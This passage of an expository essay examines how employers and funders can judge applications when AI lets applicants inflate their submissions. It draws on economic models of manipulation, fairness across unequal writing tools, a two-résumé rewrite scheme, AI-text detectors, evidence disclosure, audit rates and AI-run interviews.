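Suppose the employer has already used applicants' records to decide whom to hire, but still requires a report of 5,000 from each person it has chosen. Suppose also that AI has made everyone good enough at gaming to inflate their report by slightly more than 5,000. A chosen applicant with a latent quality of 50 and a gaming ability of 5,050 has to inflate their report by 4,950, and gives up (4,950/5,050)², or 96 percent, of the job's value to do so.

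Qian and Yu prove that this waste can approach the full value of the jobs on offer when applicants' overall skill at gaming grows faster than the differences in that skill between them. The waste can't exceed that value, because applicants would stop applying. An employer that drops the requirement in such a case hires the same people and loses nothing.

### If skill with AI goes with skill at the job

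The argument for ignoring reports assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality, but the two may be correlated, either positively or negatively. People who get more out of a language model may also be better software engineers, or AI may help weaker applicants most.

In the small model, a correlation ρ between quality and gaming ability adds the term −2ρkb²(1 − b) to the error. The table shows the best committed weight in each case.

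| Correlation | Weight, k = 1 | Error, k = 1 | Weight, k = 3 | Error, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The correlation greatly affects accuracy. It affects the best weight much less, at least when k is 1, so an employer that doesn't know the correlation may still choose a weight close to the best one.

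A positive correlation between gaming ability and quality also prevents the collapse. With a correlation of 0.5, the error never rises above 0.75, however widely gaming ability varies. When it varies widely, a high score is mostly evidence of gaming ability, which is itself partial evidence of quality.

A negative correlation doesn't help in the same way, because if the judge treated suspiciously high scores as a bad sign, applicants would lower theirs. This is unfortunate, because the limited evidence mostly suggests that AI helps weaker applicants more.

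Sometimes gaming ability is part of what the employer wants. An office whose staff will draft documents with AI has good reason to value applicants who do this well. Frankel and Kartik also cover this case, for independent abilities. In the set-up above, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the judge is trying to measure, the judge should instead commit to a weight above the fitted one. Employers who say they want people who are good with AI should therefore decide how much that skill matters to them before they choose a weight.

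In the longer term, using AI may also teach people the job. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues that AI can permanently make performance useless as a signal only if AI's capability grows faster than its effect on human learning.

### If records predict ability poorly

The collapse result shows that records are better than reports in the limit, but records can still be a weak basis for hiring. In the dual-track example, hiring on records alone gives about a quarter of the improvement over random hiring that perfect knowledge would bring.

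Real records may do much worse. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the traits employers can see on Freelancer.com explain only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. At that level, if records and ability follow bell curves, the tenth of applicants with the best records would average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in ability, compared with 1.75 for the most able tenth.

With records that weak, a heavily gamed submission can still be the better guide. In the small model with k = 10, where gaming ability varies ten times as much as quality, scores under the best committed weight explain 28 percent of the variation in quality. They would drop to 3 percent only if gaming ability varied more than 370 times as much as quality. Real submissions also contain errors unrelated to gaming, so this comparison overstates how well they predict quality. Even so, an employer should find out how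 well its records predict performance before it stops reading applications, because a long work history is hard to fake but may still predict little.

Relying on track records also does the most harm to people who don't have one yet. *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. In Qian and Yu's description of the paper, an employer weighs experience against application materials and pays to evaluate people. When AI makes the materials less informative, the employer relies more on experience and may turn away inexperienced applicants who would have been good hires. A fairly cheap assessment between the application and the full evaluation can give those applicants a chance again.

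Suppose one in ten inexperienced applicants would be a good hire, worth 100 to the employer. An interview costs 20 and always identifies the good ones. Interviewing 100 applicants costs 2,000 and yields hires worth 1,000, so the employer rejects them all without interviewing them. Suppose the employer can also use a short test that costs 2 per person and passes 80 percent of the good applicants and 20 percent of the others. Of the 100, 26 pass, and 8 of those are good. The tests and interviews together cost 720, and the hires are worth 800.

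The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Ashlagi and colleagues take the informativeness of applications as given, while Qian and Yu explain how applicants' own responses can destroy it. Qian and Yu's theorem covers only what an employer can learn from records and reports. A test, like an audit, adds information beyond these, provided applicants can't game it as unevenly as they game their letters.

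Applicants also have to be willing to take the test. *Better Together* (2025) reports that 75 percent of applicants dropped out when employers required a 30 to 40 minute AI interview at the application stage. It also describes an experiment by Hardy and colleagues with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring an AI interview cut the share who continued by about 53 percent, and the losses were concentrated among women and the most qualified applicants. In the example above, if good applicants left at a higher rate and made up only one in twenty of those who stayed, every 100 tests would cost the employer 660, including interviews, and bring in 400.

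The employer must then let the test result affect who gets hired. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models recruiters who see how many papers an applicant has written and the applicant's result on a test of understanding. If a long list of papers is enough to justify hiring someone, recruiters hire that person even after a failed test, so improving the test changes nothing. Applicants also have to know that the test is hard, because a rigorous test won't deter them if they expect to pass it easily.

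Whether the papers should still count alongside the test depends on the mix of applicants. Hiring everyone who passes the test lets in some low-potential applicants who got lucky. Requiring many papers as well keeps them out, but it reduces the number of hires and lets in some medium-potential applicants who produced their papers with AI. In the model, relying on the test alone works better if 20 percent of applicants have high potential, 50 percent medium and 30 percent low. If the shares are 20, 10 and 70 percent, requiring both works better.

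## Fairness when applicants have unequal writing tools

Giving submissions less weight limits how much an applicant can gain from skilled manipulation, but two equally good applicants can still have different chances because one finds manipulation easier. A paid language model, a career coach or fluent English can give an applicant this advantage.

### Who a raised pass mark excludes

The employer in the earlier example has a standard of 60 and a pass mark of 80. Suppose now only half the applicants have tools that let them add 20 points before the effort exceeds the job's value, while the other half can add only 5. Each group has 100 members, with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100.

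Applicants with good writing tools still need a quality of 60 to get in, but those with poor tools need 75. The 15 applicants with poor tools and a quality between 60 and 75 fail even though they are good enough for the job. Someone at 74 with poor tools is rejected, while someone at 61 with good tools gets in.

Lowering the mark to 65 admits those 15, but also admits 15 unqualified applicants with good tools, from 45 to 60. Any mark between 65 and 80 produces 15 mistakes in total. If three quarters of applicants have good tools, a mark of 80 produces the fewest mistakes, all of them rejections of qualified people in the minority without good tools.

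*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that when manipulation is harder for one group than another, any rule worth considering makes only two kinds of mistake. It accepts unqualified people from the group that finds manipulation easier and rejects qualified people from the group that finds it harder.

Separate marks of 80 and 65 would remove every mistake in the example. But employers rarely know which tools each applicant has, and Hu and colleagues note that decision makers can seldom openly apply different rules to different groups, especially legally protected ones.

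### The burden on qualified applicants

Counting an adjudicator's mistakes doesn't measure how much qualified applicants must do to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this the social burden, and defines it as the average cost a qualified applicant would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they would actually incur it.

With a mark of 80, half the qualified applicants in each group already score high enough, and the rest need 10 more points on average. Each point costs a well-equipped applicant a twentieth of the job's value and a poorly equipped one a fifth. Averaged over all qualified applicants, the social burden is therefore 25 percent of the job's value for the first group and 100 percent for the second. The second figure includes people who would have to spend more than the job is worth, up to four times as much,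 and so give up.

Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than one that ignores manipulation also places a heavier burden on qualified people. If two groups differ only in how hard it is for them to raise their scores, raising the passing mark never narrows the gap in burden between them and usually widens it. They suggest that institutions consider passing marks below the most accurate one. In the example, a passing mark of 65 produces as many mistakes as one of 80, but the two groups' burdens are only about 2 and 6 percent of the job's value. The employer would have to tolerate 15 unqualified hires instead of 15 unjust rejections.

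Groups can also start from different scores. Grammatical errors in a native speaker's application may be a sign of carelessness, but a careful non-native speaker may make the same errors. A judge that treats these errors alike puts the careful non-native speaker further below the passing mark, so raising the mark burdens them more, even if each extra point takes everyone the same effort.

Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. They calculated that the gap in burden between the two groups widened as the lender raised the score it required. They used real scores but made an assumption about how hard it is to raise them.

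### When help makes everyone worse off

Giving the poorly equipped applicants better tools lets the 15 qualified people who had been failing get in, as long as the mark stays at 80. But an employer that chooses its mark to minimise mistakes may change it.

Suppose three quarters of applicants have poor tools, so the best pass mark is 65 and every qualified applicant gets in. The employer then gives everyone a good writing assistant, which lets them all inflate their scores by up to 20 points, and the best pass mark rises to 80. A poorly equipped applicant with a quality of 70, who used to pass without inflating, now has to spend half the job's value on it. Another, with a quality of 62, used to spend 60 percent and now spends 90 percent. None of the poorly equipped applicants gain. The well-equipped also lose, since some no longer get jobs they didn't deserve and others must inflate more,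 so only the employer benefits.

Hu and colleagues prove that subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave some of its members worse off, even when the employer pays for the help and chooses the most useful amount. In one of their examples, the employer covers 44 percent of the group's costs and raises the passing mark from 39.8 to 54.6 out of 100. Some qualified members of the group now fail, and others pay more than before despite the subsidy. Hu and colleagues also show that in some cases both groups and the employer would prefer that nobody could manipulate at all.

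These examples don't establish a general law about subsidies. As a safeguard, Hu and colleagues propose keeping the same rule when offering help. The drawback for the employer in the example is that if it hands out the tools and keeps the mark at 65, poorly equipped applicants from 45 to 60 also get in.

Subsidising real improvement is more promising. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies applicants who can either manipulate their applications or make a real change that qualifies them, and considers a subsidy that lowers only the cost of the real change. The subsidy leads more people to improve, and if it is large enough, it narrows the gap between groups in how many people improve. An employer, for example, would pay for an SQL course instead of a résumé editor.

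### Two tickets for every résumé

*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer also do some of the polishing itself.

1. The employer commits to a scoring program, a pass mark and a language model for rewriting résumés.
2. Each applicant submits either their original résumé or a version rewritten by their own model, whichever would score higher.
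3. The employer's model rewrites whatever the applicant submitted.
4. The employer scores both versions and accepts the applicant if either reaches the mark.

The scheme relies on Cohen and colleagues' observation that running a résumé through a good model a second time changes little. In their theory, a rewrite keeps an applicant's facts and replaces their style with one drawn at random from the model's usual range. A résumé rewritten by the employer therefore has the same chance of passing whether or not the applicant has already used AI.

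Suppose a qualified applicant's original résumé falls just short, but a rewrite by a premium model has a 60 percent chance of passing and one by a weak model has a 20 percent chance. Under ordinary screening, the gap between applicants with the two models is 40 percentage points. If the employer adds its own rewrite by the premium model and either version can pass, the chances rise to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 percent, for the applicant with the premium model and 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 68 percent, for the applicant with the weak one. The gap shrinks to 16 points.

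The theory assumes that the employer picks the pass mark that accepts as many qualified applicants as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. Under the main theorem, if this mark is the same with and without the second ticket, the scheme never widens the gap between groups for any given résumé. Qualified members of both groups therefore do no worse, and the gap between their acceptance rates doesn't grow.

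The passing mark stays the same if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants have. If it is better, it might lift unqualified résumés to scores they couldn't reach before, and the mark would have to rise.

The employer can also repeat the rewrite n times and keep the best version. Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks exponentially towards zero as n grows. In the example, the gap is 40 × 0.4ⁿ points, which is less than half a point after five rewrites. This result requires the employer's model to be at least as good as the best model applicants use, since otherwise some résumés might pass only with a tool that the other group lacks. To meet both this requirement and the condition for a stable mark, the employer's model should be exactly as good as the best one applicants use. The condition for a stable mark is sufficient but not necessary, so the scheme may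 still work if there is a small mismatch.

The requirement of no false positives is harder to relax. If an unqualified applicant has even a 2 percent chance of passing on each try, one rewrite raises the overall chance to about 4 percent, and ten raise it to about 20 percent. With enough rewrites, the applicant is almost certain to pass.

### The résumé experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 real résumés, half from project managers and half from designers. They scored each résumé against advertisements for a product manager and a user-experience designer, and counted applicants as qualified if their occupation matched the advertised job. The employer and a random half of the applicants could use GPT-4o. The other applicants had a weaker model or none. The table shows the share of qualified applicants who were accepted, and the gap in that share between the two groups of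 applicants.

| Job | Weaker group's tool | Accepted, ordinary screening | Accepted, two tickets | Gap, ordinary screening | Gap, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Product manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Product manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 13% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
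| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |
| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 36% | 0 points | 1 point |

The scheme helped most when the weaker group had no AI. When that group had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, there was little gap to close, so a decent free tool may achieve much of what a second ticket does.

The results also show that a fairer screen may achieve little if the scoring is poor. With two tickets, the employer still rejected 86 percent of qualified applicants for the product manager job in the first row. Its decisions were right 56 percent of the time, up from 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The scoring program judged résumés by how closely their wording matched the advertisement, which is cruder than what a language model can do.

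The mark wasn't perfectly stable either. In a separate check, it rose by 1.8 points under the two-ticket scheme when the groups stayed fixed, and by 0.5 points when the researchers redrew them for each trial. The theory also sets no limit on the number of places, but if an employer has ten jobs, better scores for some applicants push others out.

### If the rewriter invents facts, or the judge likes its own prose

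The theory assumes that rewriting never changes the facts. Cohen and colleagues told the models not to add facts and found no invented ones in a sample they read, but they didn't check every résumé. Suppose an applicant writes "helped prepare weekly reports" and the employer's model turns this into "automated weekly reporting in SQL". The judge then credits a skill the applicant never claimed. An unqualified applicant may therefore be accepted through no fault of their own, which violates the no-false-positives condition. An employer should check every claim in the rewrite against the submitted version and delete any that are new.

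This check won't catch an applicant's own lies. If someone invents a credential, the scheme produces two well-written versions of the same false claim. It equalises style, but other safeguards have to catch false claims.

A judge's preference for its own prose is less of a problem if the employer rewrites every résumé with the judge's model. Suppose the judge adds 8 points to any résumé in its own style. Under ordinary screening, only applicants who used that model get the bonus. After the employer's rewrite, every applicant has a version with the bonus, and the employer can raise the pass mark by 8 points to offset it. But applicants who used the judge's model may keep an advantage if the employer rewrites with a different one. Cohen and colleagues' experiment can't show how large these effects are, because its scoring program only compared words.

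The employer's rewrite isn't neutral in style, though. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) applied classifiers trained on real college applications to essays written by older language models. Depending on the model, the classifiers attributed 74 to 90 percent of the essays to applicants with college-educated parents, but only about half of the real applicants had such parents. A rewrite may therefore help people by making them sound more privileged than they are.

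An employer could go further and score only its own rewrite. If rewriting replaced all of an applicant's style, this would close the gap at once, because the applicant's own tool would no longer matter. But someone whose original résumé would have passed might fail because of a bad rewrite, which is why Cohen and colleagues keep the better of the two versions.

### Detecting AI-written text

Employers could instead ban AI writing and reject applicants whose text a detector flags. The number of honest applicants this would hurt depends heavily on the detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several detectors on human and AI texts, including résumés. Only one, the commercial tool Pangram, kept false alarms to 0.5 percent of human texts without missing much AI writing. Open-source detectors flagged up to 78 percent of human texts, according to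 the University of Chicago's BFI, which published the study.

The research group Epoch AI also got fairly favourable results when it tested three commercial detectors. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages written before ChatGPT's release, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8 percent. All three missed at most 0.7 percent of plain AI text. They missed more when a model imitated a person's style from samples of their writing, which applicants can easily arrange.

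Non-native writers have had good reason to fear AI detectors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which one detector flagged nearly 98 percent of Chinese students' English-test essays as AI-written. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native academics. On texts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

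Human editing also changed the detectors' false alarm rates. After a professional edited the same manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25 to 32 percent, while MAGE's fell from 17 to 8 percent. Paying a human editor may therefore raise or lower an applicant's risk of being falsely flagged, depending on which detector the employer uses. The study by Park and colleagues had no native writers for comparison and didn't test the leading commercial tools, so it doesn't show that those tools discriminate.

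Autistic applicants may also be at risk. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that a 2019 detector flagged 1.7 percent of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.2 percent of posts of equal length from general forums. The difference is small, and the detector is outdated, so current ones may behave differently. Many application forms ask for short answers, which call for particular care. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) recommends separate calibration for non-native writers and advises against basing any decision about a person on a short-text detector alone.

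### A ban in practice

Even a perfect detector would identify AI use rather than poor job performance. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy that required applicants to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as mostly AI-written for 56 percent of applicants, including 69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic ones.

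False alarms don't seem to explain that difference. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, and Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-alarm rate for international applicants. Strict enforcement would still have rejected far more of them because more of them had used AI.

The program never ran an AI detector on its applications, yet using AI seems to have hurt applicants' chances. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, applicants who used it were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to be admitted than otherwise similar applicants, and about 6 points less likely after adjusting for essay quality. Unmeasured differences between applicants may account for some of this. But when Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to rate essays, the staff gave lower marks to those they believed were AI-written, even after adjustment for quality.

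According to GPTZero, about a third of the essays suspected of being AI-written were not. Under an unenforced ban, people can therefore be punished on suspicion alone, including some who obeyed the ban.

Detection also favors applicants with better tools, who can disguise AI text or train a model to imitate their own style. Those caught are therefore likely to be the applicants with the least skill or money. Jabarian and Imas note that permitted help, such as grammar correction, may be hard to distinguish from forbidden help.

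These problems favour allowing assistance openly for most jobs and grants. The employer or funder can state what help it permits, offer every applicant the same tool, and hold them responsible for every factual claim. Non-native speakers can then fix their grammar without risking an accusation. The text will no longer show how well someone writes unaided, so essay contests and jobs that require such writing need work done under supervision instead.

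### What each remedy secures

Fairness can mean that equally good applicants have equal chances, that getting in takes equal effort, that the same rule applies to everyone, or that people who write their own applications are not disadvantaged by doing so. No remedy achieves all of these.

| Remedy | What it secures | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Raised pass mark | One rule for everyone | Equal chances and equal effort |
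| Separate marks by group | Equal chances, if the employer knows each group's costs | One rule for everyone, and equal effort |
| Same tools for all, mark unchanged | Equal chances and equal effort, if people use the tools equally well | Protection for those who won't use the tools |
| Two tickets | A smaller gap in chances under one rule | Full equality, and applicants' control over their own words |
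| Many tickets | Nearly equal chances, whatever tools applicants have | Protection against unqualified people passing by luck |
| Rejecting detected AI text | Protection for those who obey a ban, if the detector is accurate | Equal chances for equally good applicants |

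## Evidence that can be checked: disclosure, audits and interviews

When everyone has the same writing tools, a false credential reads as well as a true one. To tell them apart, a judge needs evidence that an applicant can't simply write. It can ask for documents that are hard to forge, or check claims itself by phoning a former employer or holding an interview.

### What silence reveals

Suppose every applicant has taken the same exam and holds a certificate graded A, B, C or D. Applicants can withhold the certificate but can't alter it. The four grades are equally common, and their holders are worth 90, 70, 50 and 30 respectively to an employer that pays each person its best estimate of their worth.

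If nobody showed a certificate, the employer would pay everyone the average, 60. Applicants with an A or a B would then do better by showing theirs. The rest are worth 40 on average, so those with a C would show theirs too. Only those with a D would stay silent, so the employer could infer their grade.

Economists call this unravelling. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) traces it to work from the early 1980s, including separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Unravelling needs no penalties or promises, but the judge has to notice what is missing. Language models can be bad at this, as MiniMax-M3 was in the résumé tests by Roy and colleagues. An employer can help by giving the judge a fixed list of documents and having it record each one as present or absent before it scores anything.

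### When the document may not exist

Unravelling stops if the employer can't tell whether an applicant has a certificate to show. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye made this point in 1985 about companies that may or may not have news to report.

Suppose half the applicants never sat the exam and are worth 60 on average. If only the D holders hid their certificates, the applicants who showed none would be worth 54 on average. A C holder is worth less than that, so the C holders hide theirs too, and the average falls to about 53. B holders still gain by showing theirs, so no one else hides a certificate.

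The people who never sat the exam lose about 7 each because the employer can't tell them apart from applicants who sat it and withhold their results. The fewer people who never sat it, the more each of them loses. If they are only one applicant in ten, only the D holders withhold their results, and the employer values an applicant who shows no result at 39. Someone with an innocent reason for having no document then loses 21.

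The employer can avoid this by getting the results from the exam board, including a list of who sat the exam. Asking applicants whether they have a certificate doesn't help, because anyone can say no. In a dispute, an opponent may supply the missing document.

### When a promise adds nothing

Commitment helped the judge when applicants could inflate their scores. It might seem useful here too, for instance if the employer promised to reward C holders for honesty.

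To get C holders to show their certificates, the employer must pay them at least as much as it pays silent applicants. But in the example, the silent applicants who never sat the exam are worth 60 and the C holders only 50. Paying the C holders more than the others would move both groups' pay further from what they are worth. The employer therefore does best by paying both groups the same 53, as it would have without a promise.

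Hart and colleagues prove that this holds generally, assuming that applicants can hide evidence but not forge it, and can always reveal everything they have. They also assume that all applicants want the highest reward, while the judge wants the reward to be as close as possible to what the applicant deserves. Finally, they assume that applicants tell the whole truth when they have nothing to gain by hiding part of it, and that the judge takes an unexpected document at face value.

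The last condition rules out a bad outcome in which nobody shows anything. In one of their examples, a professor negotiating a salary can show the dean that a journal accepted a paper. Most professors with an acceptance are worth 102, but a few also have a rejection they could hide, and are worth only 42. If the dean assumes that anyone who shows an acceptance is hiding a rejection, no professor gains by showing one, and the dean pays everybody 60. If the dean takes the acceptance at face value, professors who have one gain by showing it. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, a 2026 paper, gives another reason to expect the outcome that is best for the judge.

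The result applies better to setting salaries or grant sizes than to yes-or-no decisions. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020) shows that an outcome meeting these conditions may not exist when the judge has only a few possible decisions. So an employer that only accepts or rejects applicants can still find it useful to publish a rule, at least to tell them how it will read their documents.

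Hart and colleagues also conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from silence. How much an AI judge should infer from a missing document depends on how many people lack one for innocent reasons. A model can't estimate that number from one application, so the employer has to find it and supply it.

### When the check leaves some slack

Many checks catch large lies but not small ones. Suppose a job requires four years of experience, and a reference check exposes any applicant who overstates theirs by more than a year. If the employer accepts claims of four years, applicants with three years will claim four and pass. If it requires claims of five years, applicants with four can pass by claiming five, but the check would expose those with three who did the same.

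As with Kephart's disguised produce, the higher requirement selects the right people only because some of them lie, and no rule that leads everyone to tell the truth can do as well.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, showed that rules under which everyone reports truthfully can always achieve whatever other rules can only when imitation is transitive. The reference check doesn't meet this condition, because three years can pass for four and four for five, but three can't pass for five. Withholding documents does meet it, since anyone who can hold back one document and then another can hold back both at once.

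Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with Partial Verification*, argue that the condition may be too restrictive, so designers shouldn't assume that it holds. An employer can sometimes make it hold by getting exact dates from payroll records. Applicants then can't claim more experience than they have, and the employer can set the requirement at four years.

### One phone call and two references

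A language model can read every claim in an application, but confirming a claim may still take a phone call. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a judge that can check only one of the facts it cares about.

Suppose an applicant has had two jobs and scored between 0 and 100 in each, with every combination of scores equally likely. The employer wants to hire people whose two scores add up to at least 100, but has time to call only one former employer. If it always calls the first and hires applicants who scored 50 or more there, it makes the wrong decision for a quarter of applicants.

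It does better by letting the applicant choose whom to call and requiring a score of at least 67. Out of 180 applicants, it now wrongly accepts 20, who did well in one job and badly in the other, and wrongly rejects 10, who were fairly good in both. That is one mistake in six instead of one in four. The required score has to rise because applicants will always choose their better reference. At 50, letting them choose would not reduce the number of mistakes.

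Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule with a single check can do better in this example. Their argument is easiest to see when each job went either well or badly and the employer wants only people who did well in both. Whichever job the employer checks, someone who did well only in that job can make the same claims as a qualified applicant and pass the check. So if the employer never rejects qualified applicants, it must sometimes accept people who did well in only one job.

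Sometimes the judge should choose at random what to check. Suppose an employer wants applicants with at least two of three qualifications, and an applicant is equally likely to have or lack each one. The employer asks applicants to name two they have and checks one of those at random. Applicants with only one qualification get through half the time, so the employer makes mistakes in 3 cases out of 16, compared with 4 out of 16 under the best rule without randomisation.

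Under these rules, an applicant whose claim turns out to be false is rejected but not punished, which limits what checking can achieve.

### How often to audit

Let g be what an applicant gains from an undetected lie and L what they lose if an audit exposes it, both compared with telling the truth. If the chance of an audit is p, lying brings an average of

(1 − p)g − pL

The applicant has no reason to lie if this is zero or less, which means

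p ≥ g/(g + L)

With a prize of 100 and a penalty of 300, the employer has to audit 25 percent of claims. If the penalty is 900, 10 percent is enough. If audits catch only half of all lies, the required rates double.

Heavy penalties therefore reduce the number of audits needed, but they also make the auditor's errors more serious. If an employer audits 250 honest applicants and wrongly accuses 2 percent of them, five people receive the heavy penalty.

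Often the only penalty is rejection, and in that case L depends on how well the applicant would have done by being honest. The table assumes that the job is worth 100 and that an applicant whose lie goes undetected is certain to get it.

| Chance of getting the job honestly | Audit rate needed if rejection is the only penalty | Audit rate needed with a further penalty of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
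| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 22.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 25% |

If rejection is the only penalty for lying, an applicant who would be rejected anyway loses nothing by lying and can expect to gain from it unless an audit is certain. Random audits therefore mostly deter applicants who had a good chance of being accepted without lying.

The employer can audit everyone it hires without auditing every applicant. If 1,000 people apply for 20 jobs, it can rank them on their claims and check the top 20 before making any offers, so nobody gets a job on unchecked claims. But applicants who have no chance if they tell the truth still lose nothing by lying. If 100 of them invent credentials that put them at the top, the employer may need 120 checks to fill its 20 places. A modest extra penalty, such as a year's ban on reapplying, would give them a reason not to lie.

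Sometimes an adjudicator learns whether a claim was true only after making the award. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a single prize whose winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim. When there are many applicants, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist.

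Shortlisting some weak applicants gives weak applicants a reason to be honest. Suppose a funder can reclaim 80 percent of a grant from a winner who lied. A weak applicant who lies and wins keeps a fifth of the money, so honesty is worthwhile only if it brings at least a fifth of a strong applicant's chance of winning. With 10 strong and 90 weak applicants, the funder would shortlist all 10 strong applicants and about 18 of the weak ones. The winner would then be a strong applicant about 36 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in a lottery among all 100.

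### Whom to check when checks cost money

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) models an employer with one job to fill. Each applicant knows their own value to the employer, who can pay to check it.

The best rule names one applicant as the default, or "favoured agent", and sets a threshold. If no other applicant's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the default applicant gets the job without a check. Otherwise, the employer checks the applicant whose claimed value minus checking cost is highest, and hires that person if the claim is true.

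Nobody gains by lying under this rule. The default applicant's own claim matters only if a rival passes the threshold, and in that case nobody gets the job without a check. An applicant who would be rejected anyway is no worse off for lying, so the paper adds a step that gives every applicant some reason to be honest. When a check exposes a lie, the employer picks another applicant at random, checks them, and hires them if they told the truth.

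To find the threshold, suppose there are two applicants, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. Let t be the rival's claim at which the employer is indifferent between checking and hiring the default applicant. The paper's formula then reduces to t²/200 = 8, so t = 40. The employer hires the default applicant without a check if the rival claims less than 40.

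On average, this rule is worth 60.8 to the employer after the cost of checks, compared with 58.7 for always checking the higher claim and 50 for picking someone at random without a check. The rule also avoids a check 40 percent of the time.

The default should usually be someone who is expensive to check, who looks good on average, or whose value is in little doubt. An internal candidate often fits the last two descriptions. The rule is less attractive on fairness, because it gives the job to a default applicant worth 10 ahead of a rival worth 39. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that when several applicants are equally suitable as the default, the employer can choose among them at random without losing anything, which at least gives them the same chance of being favoured.

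Their model assumes that a check reveals the truth perfectly and costs the applicant nothing. Interviews don't fully meet either assumption.

### Interviews before the shortlist

An interview can work as an audit of a résumé, since someone who claims to know SQL has to answer questions about it. Employers used to reserve interviews for a few finalists because of the cost. An AI interviewer can question far more people, before anyone draws up a shortlist.

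*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. In the first of two experiments, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only résumés and an automated résumé score, while others also saw a report on the interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had chosen whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those chosen using the report, 46 percent passed, compared with 29 percent of the others.

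The sample of finalists was small, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment added the interview to a live hiring process with 34,493 applications and found a difference of 20 points, which could be due to chance. Both experiments measured success by another interview, not by job performance.

In the second experiment, about 21 percent of the candidates who completed an interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. Some of them may have been nervous or out of practice rather than dishonest, but an employer relying on their résumés would still have credited them with the skill. A human expert reviewed 60 recorded interviews and agreed with 96 percent of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown any skill.

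The reports helped most with junior applicants. Aka and colleagues used past data to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured how often the prediction ranked someone who passed above someone who failed. Adding the AI interview raised that rate from 62 to 79 percent for junior jobs, and from 78 to 86 percent for other jobs. This suggests interviews can offset some of the harm to newcomers from relying on track records.

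However, most applicants drop out when an employer asks for such an interview. Those who completed it, even if they failed, were more likely to report a new job five months later than those who didn't complete it (21 percent against 16 percent). Completing the interview therefore seems to show how much someone wants a job rather than how good they would be at it.

The interview format also affects how many applicants continue. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), requiring a recorded interview, in which applicants answer set questions with nobody on the other end, cut the share who continued by 53 percent. Requiring a live online interview cut it by only 20 percent. In a follow-up study, people expected recorded interviews to be less fair and to involve more competitors.

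Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later. The recruiters tended to let the first answer influence how they scored the rest, and their scores varied with the time of day. The result suggests that recruiters miss information in interviews that an AI can use, although getting a job somewhere doesn't prove that an applicant would do well in the one they interviewed for.

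### An AI interviewer with a human judge

In the largest experiment, an AI voice agent interviewed some of the job applicants, but human recruiters judged all the answers. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines and received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that the company randomly assigned to either a human interviewer or the AI. The recruiters made every hiring decision using the interview and a standardised test.

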